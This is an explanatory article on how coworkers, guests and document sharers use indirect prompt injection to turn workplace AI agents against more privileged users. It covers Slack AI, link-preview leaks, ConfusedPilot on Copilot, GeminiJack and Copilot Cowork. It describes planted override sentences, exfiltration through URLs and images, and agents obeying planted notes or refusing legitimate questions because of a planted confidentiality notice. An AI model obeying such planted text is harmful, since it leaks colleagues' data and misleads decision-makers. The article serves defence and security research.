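# Attackers with ordinary accounts: how coworkers, issue authors and document sharers turn workplace AI agents against more privileged users

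## Attackers with ordinary accounts, and why agents act on their text

A workplace AI agent is a language model that can call tools on someone's behalf. These tools are software functions that, for example, search a company's messages, open a file, post a comment or run code. Companies connect agents to the systems their staff already use, and a user or the organisation gives the agent the rights it needs there, known as its delegated authority. When a finance manager asks an agent to summarise the week's correspondence, the agent can typically open whatever the manager can open.

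Many other people write into the same systems, and most of them can see and do less than the finance manager. Between 2024 and 2026, security researchers repeatedly showed that one of these people could reach data or actions beyond their own rights by leaving text where a more privileged user's agent would read it. A low-privilege participant, as such a person is called here, has a valid account in a shared system but narrower rights than the user or organisation the agent serves. Some agents take requests from anyone in a channel, so the attacker can ask directly instead of planting text.

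### Who the attacker is

The simplest case is an employee in another department who can post in the company's public channels and share documents with colleagues but can't open the payroll folder. A contractor or client may have a guest account that covers one channel of a chat workspace. A customer can file a support ticket that staff and their agents will later read. Anyone with an account on the code-hosting site GitHub can usually open an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository. Someone who sends an email or shares a file adds text to the recipient's documents without gaining the right to read the rest of them. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, bases its analysis on an attacker with only this last kind of access. The attacker, Bob, can send email to Alice but can do nothing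 else.

An attacker with an ordinary account, like Bob, has some advantages over the anonymous author of a hostile web page. The web page's author has to wait for an agent to visit and has little control over whose agent it will be. A colleague or guest knows whom he is targeting and what the company calls its projects, and he writes directly into the store that the agent searches. Often he can also read what the agent posts. However, his account usually has a name on it, so an investigator can trace the text back to him. This deterrent is much weaker for an attacker who uses a throwaway GitHub account.

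The low-privilege participant also differs from the insider who already has access to the data. A payroll clerk who copies the salary file needs no agent, and old remedies apply, such as keeping logs and giving fewer people access. The low-privilege participant lacks her access and uses the agent to exploit someone else's. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists malicious users separately from outsiders who control an email, document or ticket. The low-privilege participant resembles both, because he holds an account as a user does, but his text reaches the agent in tool results, as an outsider's would.

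### How planted text reaches the model

An agent works in a loop. The model receives a context window, which is all the text it processes at one time, including the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools. It then generates more text, some of which takes the form of a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the window, and the model generates again. So a message found by a search ends up in the same window as the request that led to the search, even though the person who wrote the message has never dealt with the agent.

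Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) named this attack indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. The attacker places instructions in content that a model later reads while doing a task for someone else, whereas in direct prompt injection the attacker types them into the interface. Greshake and colleagues tested the attack on mock applications that could read and send email, and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time. In one test, the planted text instructed Bing Chat to learn the user's real name. It got the name over several turns of small talk, then offered the user a link with the name encoded in it. They also found that Bing Chat's filters stopped certain prompts in the chat box but missed them when they arrived inside a page.

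*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent, and an outside source that the agent consults. The paper calls the problem an authority mismatch, because the source influences what the agent does without having the right to direct it. Inside a company the mismatch is more a matter of degree, since a colleague has some authority to make requests and write notes that others should follow, but less than a manager has.

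### Why the model has no reliable boundary

SQL injection is a similar problem in database software, but it has a fix. An attacker types database commands into, say, the name field of a web form, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the engine never interprets the data as a command. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the same fix isn't available for language models. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that operation separates instructions from data.

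Developers use role tags to mark which text comes from the operator, the user or a tool, and model makers train their models not to obey commands in tool output. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether those labels survive inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in which every line was wrapped in user tags. In effect, the model had sorted the text by how it sounded. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% and as user text at only 2%.

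Attacks succeeded more often when this confusion was greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that 2% succeeded where the classifier measured the least confusion and 70% where it measured the most. The method requires access to a model's internals, so it can't directly show how much the newest commercial models have the same problem.

Model size alone doesn't seem to improve the separation of instructions from data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) compared models from Gemma-2B up to GPT-4 and found no stronger separation in the larger ones. However, those models are now old, and the test used system and user prompts as rough stand-ins for instructions and data. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) instead changed the architecture, rotating the numerical representation of every data token so that the same word is represented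 differently depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. Their models separated the two better and were more resistant to attacks in injection benchmarks, with no loss of general performance.

Commercial models have improved too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Contestants succeeded against every model, with rates from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen.

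Later figures are lower still for the best model. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, the security firm behind that competition, attackers succeeded within fifteen attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to figures quoted in Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Anthropic's own tests of browser agents produced no successful attack across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. OpenAI's figures for Sol differ greatly by route, with about 0.05% of direct attacks working, compared with 3.77% of attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Schneier thinks that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that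 developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

These rates are less reassuring when the attacker has an account, because he can try again later with different wording. The Sol results suggest that repetition helps, since a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time and fifteen attempts raised the rate to 20.0%. His text also needn't look like an attack. Bhatt and colleagues point out that Alice's manager might email her to ask for a project's revenue, and Bob might plant the same request in the same words. The two requests differ only in who is asking, so a model that has learned to spot suspicious commands has little to detect.

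In one case from *APEX-Harm* (2026), a test of agents in shared professional workspaces, a note among the project files listed recording the project's passphrase in a shared folder as a condition of access to the archive. The model GLM 5.3 Flash wrote the passphrase into the shared folder and cited the note as a requirement. This single transcript doesn't show how often agents comply, but it shows that an instruction can work with little disguise when it resembles office procedure.

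### Four elements of an attack

Four elements describe any attack of this kind: where the attacker can write, what triggers the agent, whose authority the agent uses, and the return path, the route by which stolen data reaches the attacker. In an invented example, a company gives a guest from an outside design agency access to one channel of its chat workspace. A manager at the company uses the same channel and can also open a file of her team's salaries, which the guest can't. The company's agent answers requests by searching whatever the person asking is allowed to read.

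The guest can post only in the channel. He writes there that cost summaries for the project should list each person's current pay, and makes the post look like a note on reporting conventions. In another system he might use a ticket field, an issue or a shared document. Much of the attacker's work is choosing a place that the agent will search and wording the text so that the search returns it.

The guest's note has no effect until something triggers the agent. On Monday the manager asks the agent to summarise the project's costs and post the summary in the channel. The agent searches for the project's name, and the results include the note. An attacker who relies on a request like this has to wait for it, and it may never come. Some agents start on an event instead, such as a new ticket, so the attacker can choose when they run.

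The agent now looks for pay data with the manager's authority, so the salary file opens and no permission check fails. This can happen even if the company's product uses permission-aware retrieval, meaning search that gives the model only content the asking user may read. That check would have stopped the guest if he had asked for the salaries himself, but the manager is the one asking, and she may read the file. The check doesn't consider who wrote the note. Some agents instead run under an account that the organisation set up for them, and its rights can exceed those of everyone in the conversation.

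The return path here is the channel, where the agent posts the summary with the salaries in it and the guest reads it like any other member. If the manager had asked for a private answer, the guest would have needed another route, such as a link that sends the data to his own server when she clicks it. Having a person review the agent's output gives only limited protection. Bhatt and colleagues describe an emailed reply that hides the secret figure in an innocuous detail, so Alice reviews the draft, sees nothing wrong and sends it. An attacker needs a return path only for exfiltration, which means moving protected data to a place he can read. A guest who wanted the agent to delete a file or alter a figure would not need one.

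### The lethal trifecta and the confused deputy

Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term prompt injection, has a shorter test for whether an agent is vulnerable to data theft. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Slack AI had all three in 2024, when a public message could expose a private key. So did GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP, an open standard for connecting language models to external tools and data) in 2025, when a public issue exposed private repositories. Willison wrote about these cases in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* (2024) and *GitHub MCP Exploited*.

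The trifecta covers the attacker's place to write, the borrowed authority and the return path, but not the trigger. Willison's examples of sending data out are mostly web requests and links that reach an attacker's server, and he notes that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by closing that route. Among colleagues, though, data can reach an attacker without leaving the company. In the invented example, the salaries stay within the company's chat system but move from a file the guest can't open to a channel he can, so a company that watches only its outgoing traffic would miss the leak.

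The manager's agent is what computer security has long called a confused deputy, a program that someone with less authority induces to use its authority for their own ends. Hardy told the original story in *The Confused Deputy*. A compiler had permission to write in a system directory, and a user named the billing file in that directory as the destination for his debugging output, so the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy's remedy was to give the program a separate permission for each file, one from the system and one from the user, so that it could never apply the system's rights to the user's request. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that no repair inside the model will remove the risk. He advises developers to put the limits in ordinary software around the model and to assume that some planted text will get through.

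## Slack AI, 2024: a public message that exposed a private key

In August 2024 the security firm PromptArmor reported that any member of a Slack workspace could steal secrets from private channels they couldn't open. Slack is a workplace chat service owned by Salesforce, and its add-on Slack AI answered staff's plain-language questions using the workspace's messages. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2024) describes two demonstrations. In both, Slack AI only searched messages and wrote an answer. PromptArmor sells monitoring of the AI features in other companies' products, so it had a commercial interest in the finding.

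### The key and the error message

In the first demonstration, a user stored an API key (a secret string that lets software log in to a service) in a private channel with no other members. The attacker had an account in the same workspace but no access to that channel. The attacker created a public channel, stayed its only member and posted one message there.

The attacker's message began as though it contained the key for the same service. The rest told Slack AI to answer with an error notice and a link for logging in again, which led to his website. He didn't know the key, so he put a placeholder word in the link's address and told the model to replace it with the real key.

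The attack took effect when the user asked Slack AI for her key. The search matched both her own note and the attacker's message, and both went into the model's context window. The model then followed the instructions in the attacker's message. It showed the user a short error notice and a link to reauthenticate, with the key hidden in the link's address. When she clicked, her browser sent the full address to the attacker's server. Web servers routinely log requests, so he could read the key in his log.

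The theft depended on the user clicking the link, and she could have noticed its strange address by hovering over it. But the link would have looked plausible, because her request had just returned an error and login sessions at work often expire.

PromptArmor says the attacker doesn't need to know what secrets a private channel holds. In this demonstration, though, the attacker knew the name of the service and used it so that the search would match his message to the user's question. The search also returned other messages about API keys. PromptArmor took this as a sign that a planted message might capture secrets it didn't name, but didn't demonstrate it. PromptArmor also gave no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack could work but not how reliably. Willison treated the key as only an illustration and worried more about how many chances an attacker has to plant text in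 a workspace and how many kinds of private detail a link could carry.

### A question about the manager's messages

In the second demonstration, which involved no secret, the attacker again posted in a public channel where he was the only member, but this time his message named someone, such as the user's manager. When the user asked Slack AI about that person's messages, the answer contained the same invitation to log in again, with a link to the attacker's site.

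This is phishing, in which an attacker lures someone to a fake page and collects whatever they type there. Most phishing arrives in a message from a stranger, but this link appeared in Slack's own answer to the user's question. PromptArmor pointed out that the attacker could also target a particular executive by naming that executive's manager or a close subordinate in the planted text.

The user could have traced the answer to the attacker more easily in the manager demonstration than in the key demonstration. Slack AI attached citations to its answers, and an older version of Slack's security page told users they could follow a citation to the original message and check it. In the manager demonstration, the citation led to the attacker's channel. In the key demonstration, it led only to the user's own private channel, although the attacker's message had determined what the answer looked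 like. His message also didn't appear on the first page of search results. A user who wondered about the error notice and checked its source would therefore have found her own note and been reassured.

PromptArmor concluded that the citations were fairly random. A later version of Slack's page says only that answers "may include" citations.

SC Media noted in its report on the disclosure that posting in public carried some risk, because anyone in the workspace could open the attacker's channel. But other members would see it only if they searched for it, and large workspaces have more public channels than anyone keeps track of.

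### Why the permission check did not help

Slack says that its AI features use only data the member can access at the time of the request, and that an AI search never returns anything ordinary search would not. This permission-aware retrieval worked as designed in both demonstrations. The user could read her own private channel, and she could also read the attacker's public channel, because every member of a workspace can search and view public channels without joining them.

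Slack's rule requires the person asking to have permission to read every message that reaches the model. Only the user could read the key, and everyone in the workspace could read the attacker's message, so the rule allowed both through. The attacker didn't have permission to read the key. His text decided where the key went, but the rule didn't cover his access because he wasn't the one asking.

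In an ordinary search, this gap does little harm. The user would see her note and the attacker's message as separate results, and she'd be unlikely to paste her key into a link because a stranger's message told her to. Slack AI gave both messages to a model, which put the key into the attacker's link.

A narrower search would have helped only partly. If Slack AI had searched only the channels the user had joined, it would have missed the attacker's one-person channel. But the attacker could then have posted the same text in a channel that everyone joins, where someone would have been more likely to notice it. Staff would also have lost answers from public channels they hadn't joined, which is a large part of what a company-wide search is for.

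Slack could have caught the attack from permissions alone only by checking whether the author of the public message could read the message containing the key. That check would also have flagged many harmless answers, since most people who write in public channels can't read a given colleague's private channels.

### Slack's reply and the patch

PromptArmor reported the problem to Slack on 14 August 2024. Slack asked for more information the next day, and PromptArmor sent more videos and screenshots and said it intended to publish. Slack asked another question on 16 August, which PromptArmor answered. On 19 August, Slack replied that it had reviewed the report and considered the evidence insufficient. PromptArmor published its account on 20 August.

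In response to the first of PromptArmor's videos, Slack wrote that the information in the answer came from a public channel, as the reference in the video showed. All members can search and view public messages whether or not they have joined the channel, and Slack added, "This is intended behavior." Slack described the search accurately but addressed only whether the user should have been able to see the public message. PromptArmor had complained about what that message caused the model to do with her private one. Willison read the reply as a sign that Slack didn't yet understand the nature or severity of the problem.

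The inconsistent citations may have contributed to the misunderstanding. Slack relied on the reference visible in the video, and a reference to a public channel would suggest that no private data was involved. This explanation fits the manager demonstration, where the citation led to the attacker's public channel, but not the published key demonstration, where it led to the private channel. PromptArmor didn't say which demonstration the first video recorded. It credited Slack's security team with responding promptly and making a real effort to understand the issue.

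PromptArmor published its findings six days after reporting them to Slack, largely because of a change Slack made on the day of the report, 14 August. Slack AI had previously read only messages, but from that date it also drew on uploaded files and connected drives such as Google Drive. An attacker might then not need a Slack account, because a member could download a PDF with hidden instructions and upload it to Slack without noticing them. PromptArmor had finished testing before the change and never tried this variant, though it thought the attack was highly likely to work. It advised administrators to restrict Slack AI's access to files in the meantime. Other researchers later carried out attacks through shared files against Microsoft's and Google's assistants.

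Slack deployed a patch on 20 August, the day PromptArmor published, and announced it the next day. Slack (2024) described a scenario in which someone with an existing account in the same workspace could, "under very limited and specific circumstances", phish users for certain data. It said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

The announcement didn't explain what the patch changed. A spokesperson's statement in ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages* added only that malicious actors could no longer use the issue to trick others into sharing sensitive data. Slack didn't directly confirm to SC Media that it had patched the problem PromptArmor described, although its announcement referred to a researcher's blog post from the same day. Salesforce didn't answer SC Media's question about instructions hidden in files.

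Slack may have removed links from answers, screened the messages sent to the model or excluded some channels from the search. Each change would leave different attacks open. Removing links, for example, would stop both demonstrations, but a planted message could still make an answer false.

Slack described the issue as phishing, which also fits the manager demonstration better than the key demonstration. A phishing victim has to type something into a fake page, but the user who lost her key only had to click a link, because the model had already put the key in its address. Training staff not to enter passwords on unfamiliar pages wouldn't have protected her.

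Slack had no evidence of unauthorised access, but that is weak reassurance because this attack leaves little evidence. Slack said its search answers were temporary and weren't stored on devices or servers. The key also left through the user's own browser. An investigator might still have found the planted message, unless the attacker had deleted it.

### Links that leak without a click

Link previews in chat services can remove the need for a click. When someone posts a message containing a link, Slack's servers fetch the linked page to build a preview, such as a title and picture under the message. Slack calls this unfurling. The request sends the same full address to the same server as a click would. If a model has put a secret in the address, the attacker receives it as soon as the message appears.

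Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, a 2024 post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, explains how link previews can leak data from apps that post to Slack. Rehberger posted a link from a short program, and his web server recorded a request from Slack's preview service. An attacker could use prompt injection to make a vulnerable app post a link to the attacker's server with part of the conversation in the address. Slack would then send that text to the attacker when it requested the preview. Willison (2024) wrote in a note on the post that he hadn't thought of this route before.

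Developers can prevent it by switching off previews for each message their app posts, using one setting for pages of text and another for images, video and audio. According to Slack's *Unfurling links in messages*, a guide for developers, Slack's servers must fetch every URL in a message to determine what kind of content it leads to. This suggests that a request can go out even when no preview appears, so a developer can't tell whether an app is safe by looking at the channel. The guide now advises developers to consider disabling previews for messages written by a language model.

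A 2025 case shows what can happen when a developer leaves link previews on. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published example MCP servers, including one that let an agent read and post in Slack. In a demonstration for Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* (2025), Rehberger asked Claude's desktop app to analyse a document and post a summary to his team. The document contained planted instructions to include a link whose address contained the latest message from another channel. The agent posted the link in a private channel, and Slack sent the message to Rehberger's web server when it requested a preview of the link.

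Rehberger pointed out that link previews can leak what the agent posts, even if a user restricts this MCP server to one private channel. Letting the agent post there without approval can therefore be unsafe, even when only trusted colleagues can read the channel. Unlike the agency guest in the invented example, the attacker here didn't need to be in the channel, or even in the workspace.

Rehberger reported the flaw to Anthropic on 27 May 2025, and Anthropic archived the server two days later. He couldn't tell whether his report was the reason. Anthropic had no plan to fix vulnerabilities in archived servers, although people were still downloading this one more than 14,000 times a week.

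The flaw has an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NIST's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* (2025). VulnCheck, a security company, scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while Embrace The Red gave it 7.5. VulnCheck scored it as an attack that needs no action from a user. The final step needs none, but in both of Rehberger's demonstrations a user had first asked the agent to process a hostile file.

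PromptArmor later examined the same weakness in other messaging apps. Its *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reported that OpenClaw, an agent that people can instruct through such apps, was exposed by default on Telegram. One line in OpenClaw's configuration file turned link previews off. PromptArmor also ran a public website where people could test their own agents and report the results. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* listed Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, among the affected platforms. Because volunteers chose what to test, the website's results can show which combinations of agent and app are vulnerable, but not how common they are.

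PromptArmor wants messaging apps to let developers disable link previews in particular chats or channels. A company can also check links on the agent's side, as OpenAI does with a safeguard meant to keep its agents from leaking user data through the URLs they fetch. OpenAI cautions that the safeguard doesn't guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy.

### Slack's AI search since 2024

Slack's AI search now draws on messages and most types of uploaded file, so the file-based variant of the attack, which PromptArmor never tested, involves a standard feature. Slack says file search is on by default and that owners and administrators can restrict it.

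Slack has also added protections called AI Guardrails, which it says cover all its native AI features. According to Slack, they include URL filtering against phishing and "context engineering", which controls what text reaches the model and in what form, to reduce the risk of prompt injection. Slack also uses content filters that are meant to block prompt attacks by default. Administrators can turn these filters off, but the other guardrails stay on.

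Slack says its content filters analyse users' queries before they reach its search answers or Slackbot, its built-in assistant. Filtering queries would not have caught the 2024 attack, because the user asked an ordinary question and the hostile text came from the search results. URL filtering might have stopped it, since both demonstrations depended on a link to the attacker's site. Slack's descriptions don't explain how the filter decides which links to block, and they include no test results.

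Tracing an attack may have become easier. Slack says every AI action now generates an audit log with the acting user, the action and the relevant context. In the key theft, the acting user would be the victim, so the log would help an investigator find the attacker only if the context included the messages the search had retrieved.

Slack is also opening its search to agents that other companies build. Kemple's *Data & security best practices for agentic Slack apps*, a post on Slack's developer blog last updated in April 2026, describes a search interface that lets an agent find only what the user running the query may see. Like the 2024 rule, this doesn't prevent a search from returning a colleague's planted public message alongside the user's private ones. Slack describes its guardrails as protections for its native features, so outside developers can't assume the guardrails will stop planted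 text or remove dangerous links in their own agents.

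## Shared documents in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Gemini Enterprise

Slack AI answered from chat messages in the 2024 attack. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, and Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for large organisations, also draw on a company's documents and email, so a low-privilege user has more places to plant text. In 2024 researchers showed that a junior employee's document could make Copilot give a senior colleague false answers. In 2025 a security firm used a shared file to make Gemini Enterprise send company data to an attacker.

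### How a passage gets into an answer

A language model can't read all of a company's files each time someone asks a question, so the software around it first picks out a few relevant passages. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo et al., 2024) describes the usual steps. Ahead of time, the system cuts documents into blocks, turns each block into a vector (a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers), and stores the vectors in an index. When an employee asks a question, the system turns it into a vector and selects the blocks that match it best. The model receives the question and the selected blocks together and generates an answer, which goes through a compliance check before the employee sees it.

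The match depends on a passage's subject, regardless of whether the passage is true or its author has any authority to write about that subject, so a junior salesperson's report on winter sales can match as well as her manager's. Permission-aware retrieval also checks that the person asking may read the file, but the author can satisfy that check by sharing the file with that person. Anyone who can share a file with an employee can therefore try to get it into that employee's answers. The attacker needs to guess a subject the employee will ask about and use the words the employee is likely to use. A commercial product may weigh other signals, and RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe Copilot's retrieval only to the best of their knowledge.

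### ConfusedPilot: a false sales report

RoyChowdhury and colleagues, most of them at the University of Texas at Austin, studied an attacker who works for the company and whose only relevant ability is to store a document on the company's drive and share it. They excluded attackers who type into the victim's assistant, alter the model or break into the software. Mohit Tiwari, the professor who supervised the work, is also chief executive of Symmetry Systems, a data security firm, according to the firm's own account of the research, *ConfusedPilot* (Mandy, 2024).

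The researchers tested the commercial version of Copilot with files stored in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents within a company. They generated the files from HotpotQA, a public collection of questions and answers. They explained the attacks using an invented clothing company, where a regional manager writes a report showing that jacket sales rose in every area and recommending expansion. A saleswoman in her division wants the company to leave the region, so she shares a report in the same format that shows sales falling everywhere and recommends closure. The sales director, who will make the decision, asks Copilot how jackets are selling.

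The false report alone didn't work, because Copilot summarised both reports, named their authors and linked to each. The director would have noticed the contradiction and probably questioned the saleswoman.

She then added a sentence saying that her report overrode all others and that the assistant should cite nothing else. Copilot now gave the director only the falling sales and the plan to close. The sentence had the same effect at the start, in the middle or at the end of the report. The saleswoman needed no rights over the manager's report, which was still on the drive. According to RoyChowdhury and colleagues, passages from both reports reached the model, but it left out the genuine report when it generated its answer.

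The answer still linked to the saleswoman's file, so the director could have seen who wrote it. When she added a sentence telling Copilot not to cite the document, for privacy reasons, the link disappeared. The director might have taken the missing source as a warning, or he might have assumed that the answer came from Copilot's general knowledge, which RoyChowdhury and colleagues think would make the false figures more credible.

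In another version, the saleswoman's report also carried a confidentiality notice. Copilot then refused to answer the question, citing security policy, even though the manager's genuine report contained nothing secret. The director could still have found that report by hand, but a junior employee had used a safeguard against leaks to stop Copilot from answering questions on a subject she chose.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured how quickly the attacks took effect by repeating the same question until the answer changed. With one planted document among 100 genuine ones on the subject, the overriding sentence took 74 seconds to work. With five among 500, it took 336 seconds. Planting 50 among 500 did not speed up the attack, which took 406 seconds. They attribute the delays to the time Copilot needed to index the files. Removing the citation took 623 seconds in the larger collection, but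 87 seconds if the overriding sentence was already working.

The paper gives no success rates, so these figures don't show how often the attacks failed. Its printed answers may also be illustrations instead of copies of Copilot's output. Several pair the saleswoman's percentages with the manager's revenue figures, and the paper doesn't mention this. The work is best read as showing that such attacks could succeed against Copilot in 2024. RoyChowdhury and colleagues report no reply from Microsoft.

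### After the attacker deletes the file

Copilot searched its index rather than the files themselves, and it updated the index only periodically. A document could therefore still affect answers after its author deleted it. RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured how long this lasted for both planted and genuine documents. They removed either the whole file or only the relevant text, then asked Copilot for an answer or a new document on the subject.

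| What the researchers removed | Still in Copilot's answers for | Still in new documents for |
|---|---|---|
| False text, edited out of the planted file | 74 seconds | 39 seconds |
| The whole planted file | 42 seconds | not at all |
| Genuine text, edited out of its file | 183 seconds | 143 seconds |
| The whole genuine file | 164 seconds | not at all |

During that window the director would have received the false figures with a link that led to an error page. RoyChowdhury and colleagues conclude that he couldn't have identified the attacker, although an administrator with access to logs or deleted files probably could. But the director would have had to ask within 42 seconds of the deletion. The saleswoman could more easily have deleted the file after he received his answer, and the link would still have led to an error page when he tried it.

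The researchers also see a risk to secrecy. Someone may share a confidential document by mistake and withdraw it before anyone opens it but after Copilot has indexed the text. The researchers timed only edits and deletions, so the results don't show how long a file would stay readable after its sharing permissions were withdrawn.

The false figures could last much longer if someone copied them. The director, believing Copilot's answer, might paste it into a planning document, which Copilot would index under his name and use to answer other people's questions. The saleswoman could then delete her report, and the error would remain in the director's document. RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested the overriding sentence combined with a later deletion, but they give no results on whether the error spreads from one document to another.

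The saleswoman wanted a wrong answer to reach the director. She never tried to read anything she wasn't allowed to, so she didn't need a way to get data back. The manager could have spotted the false figures at once, but she had no reason to see the director's conversation with Copilot. Microsoft has observed numerous real attempts to bias AI assistants by planting lasting recommendations in them, though these came through links that fill in a prompt when clicked, not through shared files.

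### GeminiJack: a file that waits for a search

In December 2025 Noma Security, which sells protection for AI systems and agents, published an attack on Gemini Enterprise called GeminiJack. The attack also affected Vertex AI Search, a product for building search tools that Google Cloud (2026) now lists as Agent Search. The attacker could be a colleague or an outsider. Sasi Levi, who leads Noma's security research, told TechFinitive (*GeminiJack zero-click vulnerability exposes dangerous underbelly of the AI revolution*) that the attacker's instructions could sit in "a shared or externally contributed document".

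*GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* (Paganini, 2025) reproduces Noma's description of the attack. The attacker shares an ordinary-looking Google Doc, calendar event or email with someone in the company. Its text includes instructions to search for sensitive terms and put the results in the address of an image on the attacker's server. Later, an employee asks Gemini Enterprise for something routine, such as the budget plans for the last quarter. The search selects the attacker's document because it mentions budgets. The model then follows the planted instructions along with the employee's request, searches the company's other connected sources and includes the image in its answer. When the employee's browser tries to load the image, it sends the collected text to the attacker as part of the address.

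In the Slack demonstrations, the victim had to click a link, but here the browser loaded an image automatically, so the employee had no suspicious link to judge. Levi told TechFinitive that Google hadn't filtered the HTML in Gemini's output. HTML is the code that determines what a browser displays, including which images it fetches.

The employee also didn't have to open the attacker's file. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* describes Noma's example of a Google Doc about budgets that the attacker shares without a notification. The employee would still get the budget information she had asked for. Security firms call this kind of attack "zero-click", which is accurate for the theft, but the attacker still had to wait for someone to search for the right subject. He didn't need to know the company well. General words such as "confidential",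 "acquisition" or "salary" were enough to direct the search to sensitive material, according to TechRepublic's *GeminiJack Zero-Click Flaw Exposed Millions of Users in Google Workspace AI*.

Paganini writes that an attacker could have used a single planted text to take years of email and entire document stores. This seems to describe what Gemini could search, not what Noma extracted. Web servers commonly limit the length of a URL, so one image request could hardly carry that much data, and an attacker would have needed many requests or many searches. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* reports that Noma published a video in which it extracted information from a Gemini Enterprise environment.

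The possible loss also depends on whose access rights the search used, which Noma's wording leaves unclear. An organisation chooses in advance which sources the system can search, and the system then has "persistent access to these data sources for all user queries", according to Noma, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. If each search was also limited to files the employee could read, an attacker would have gained far more from a finance director's question than from an intern's. If it wasn't, any employee's question would have exposed every connected source.

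### Google's response

Noma reported the flaw to Google on the day it found it, which Paganini gives as 05/06/25. That could mean 6 May or 5 June, which may explain why SecurityWeek places the report in May and other outlets in June. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google confirmed receipt in August and then worked with Noma on a fix. SC Media says they had resolved the problem by November. Google told SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate and that it had mitigated the vulnerability. Slack, by contrast, at first said the behaviour in its own case was intended.

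Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search work with their retrieval and indexing systems. Google also separated the two products, so Vertex AI Search no longer uses the same language-model processes. Noma wrote that the fix addressed the core issue of confusion between instructions and content. But Levi told SC Media that Google hadn't disclosed the technical details, and that Noma didn't know whether Google had cleaned the content, changed how the software interpreted it or rebuilt the retrieval process. Noma could check whether its own attack still worked, but it had less basis for saying that the underlying confusion was gone. No model maker has claimed to have eliminated that confusion.

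Gemini Enterprise also includes Model Armor, a filter that screens users' prompts and the model's responses. Screening prompts would miss GeminiJack, just as Slack's query filters would have missed the 2024 attack. Screening responses might catch it, if the filter treats an image address containing company data as suspicious. AI Agent Index's *Gemini Enterprise* entry found no third-party testing of the product.

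Google has since adopted a check that compares an agent's proposed tool calls with what the user asked for, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. This kind of check could stop a budget question from leading to a search for salaries. But it is part of Google's platform for building agents, and it wouldn't necessarily cover an image in an answer, because the browser fetches the image without a tool call.

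### Copilot Cowork and files that colleagues pass on

A 2026 attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that works across Microsoft 365 with the user's own permissions, also used images to send data to the attacker. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a test in which the victim uploaded a skill, a file of instructions for a certain kind of task. The attacker had written five of its 81 lines. When the victim asked for a summary of the week's work, Cowork loaded the skill and collected links that let anyone download the victim's recent files without logging in. It put these links into the addresses of images in a Teams message to the victim, and when the victim opened the message, the links went to the attacker.

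According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks permission before it sends a message, but PromptArmor found that messages to the user's own account went out without approval. The attack worked in all five trials. PromptArmor first ran it with Cowork on its automatic setting, which switches between two Claude models. When PromptArmor selected the more advanced model, Opus 4.7, the same planted text worked and the agent leaked more documents. Willison (2026) called preventing exfiltration the biggest continuing challenge in designing such systems.

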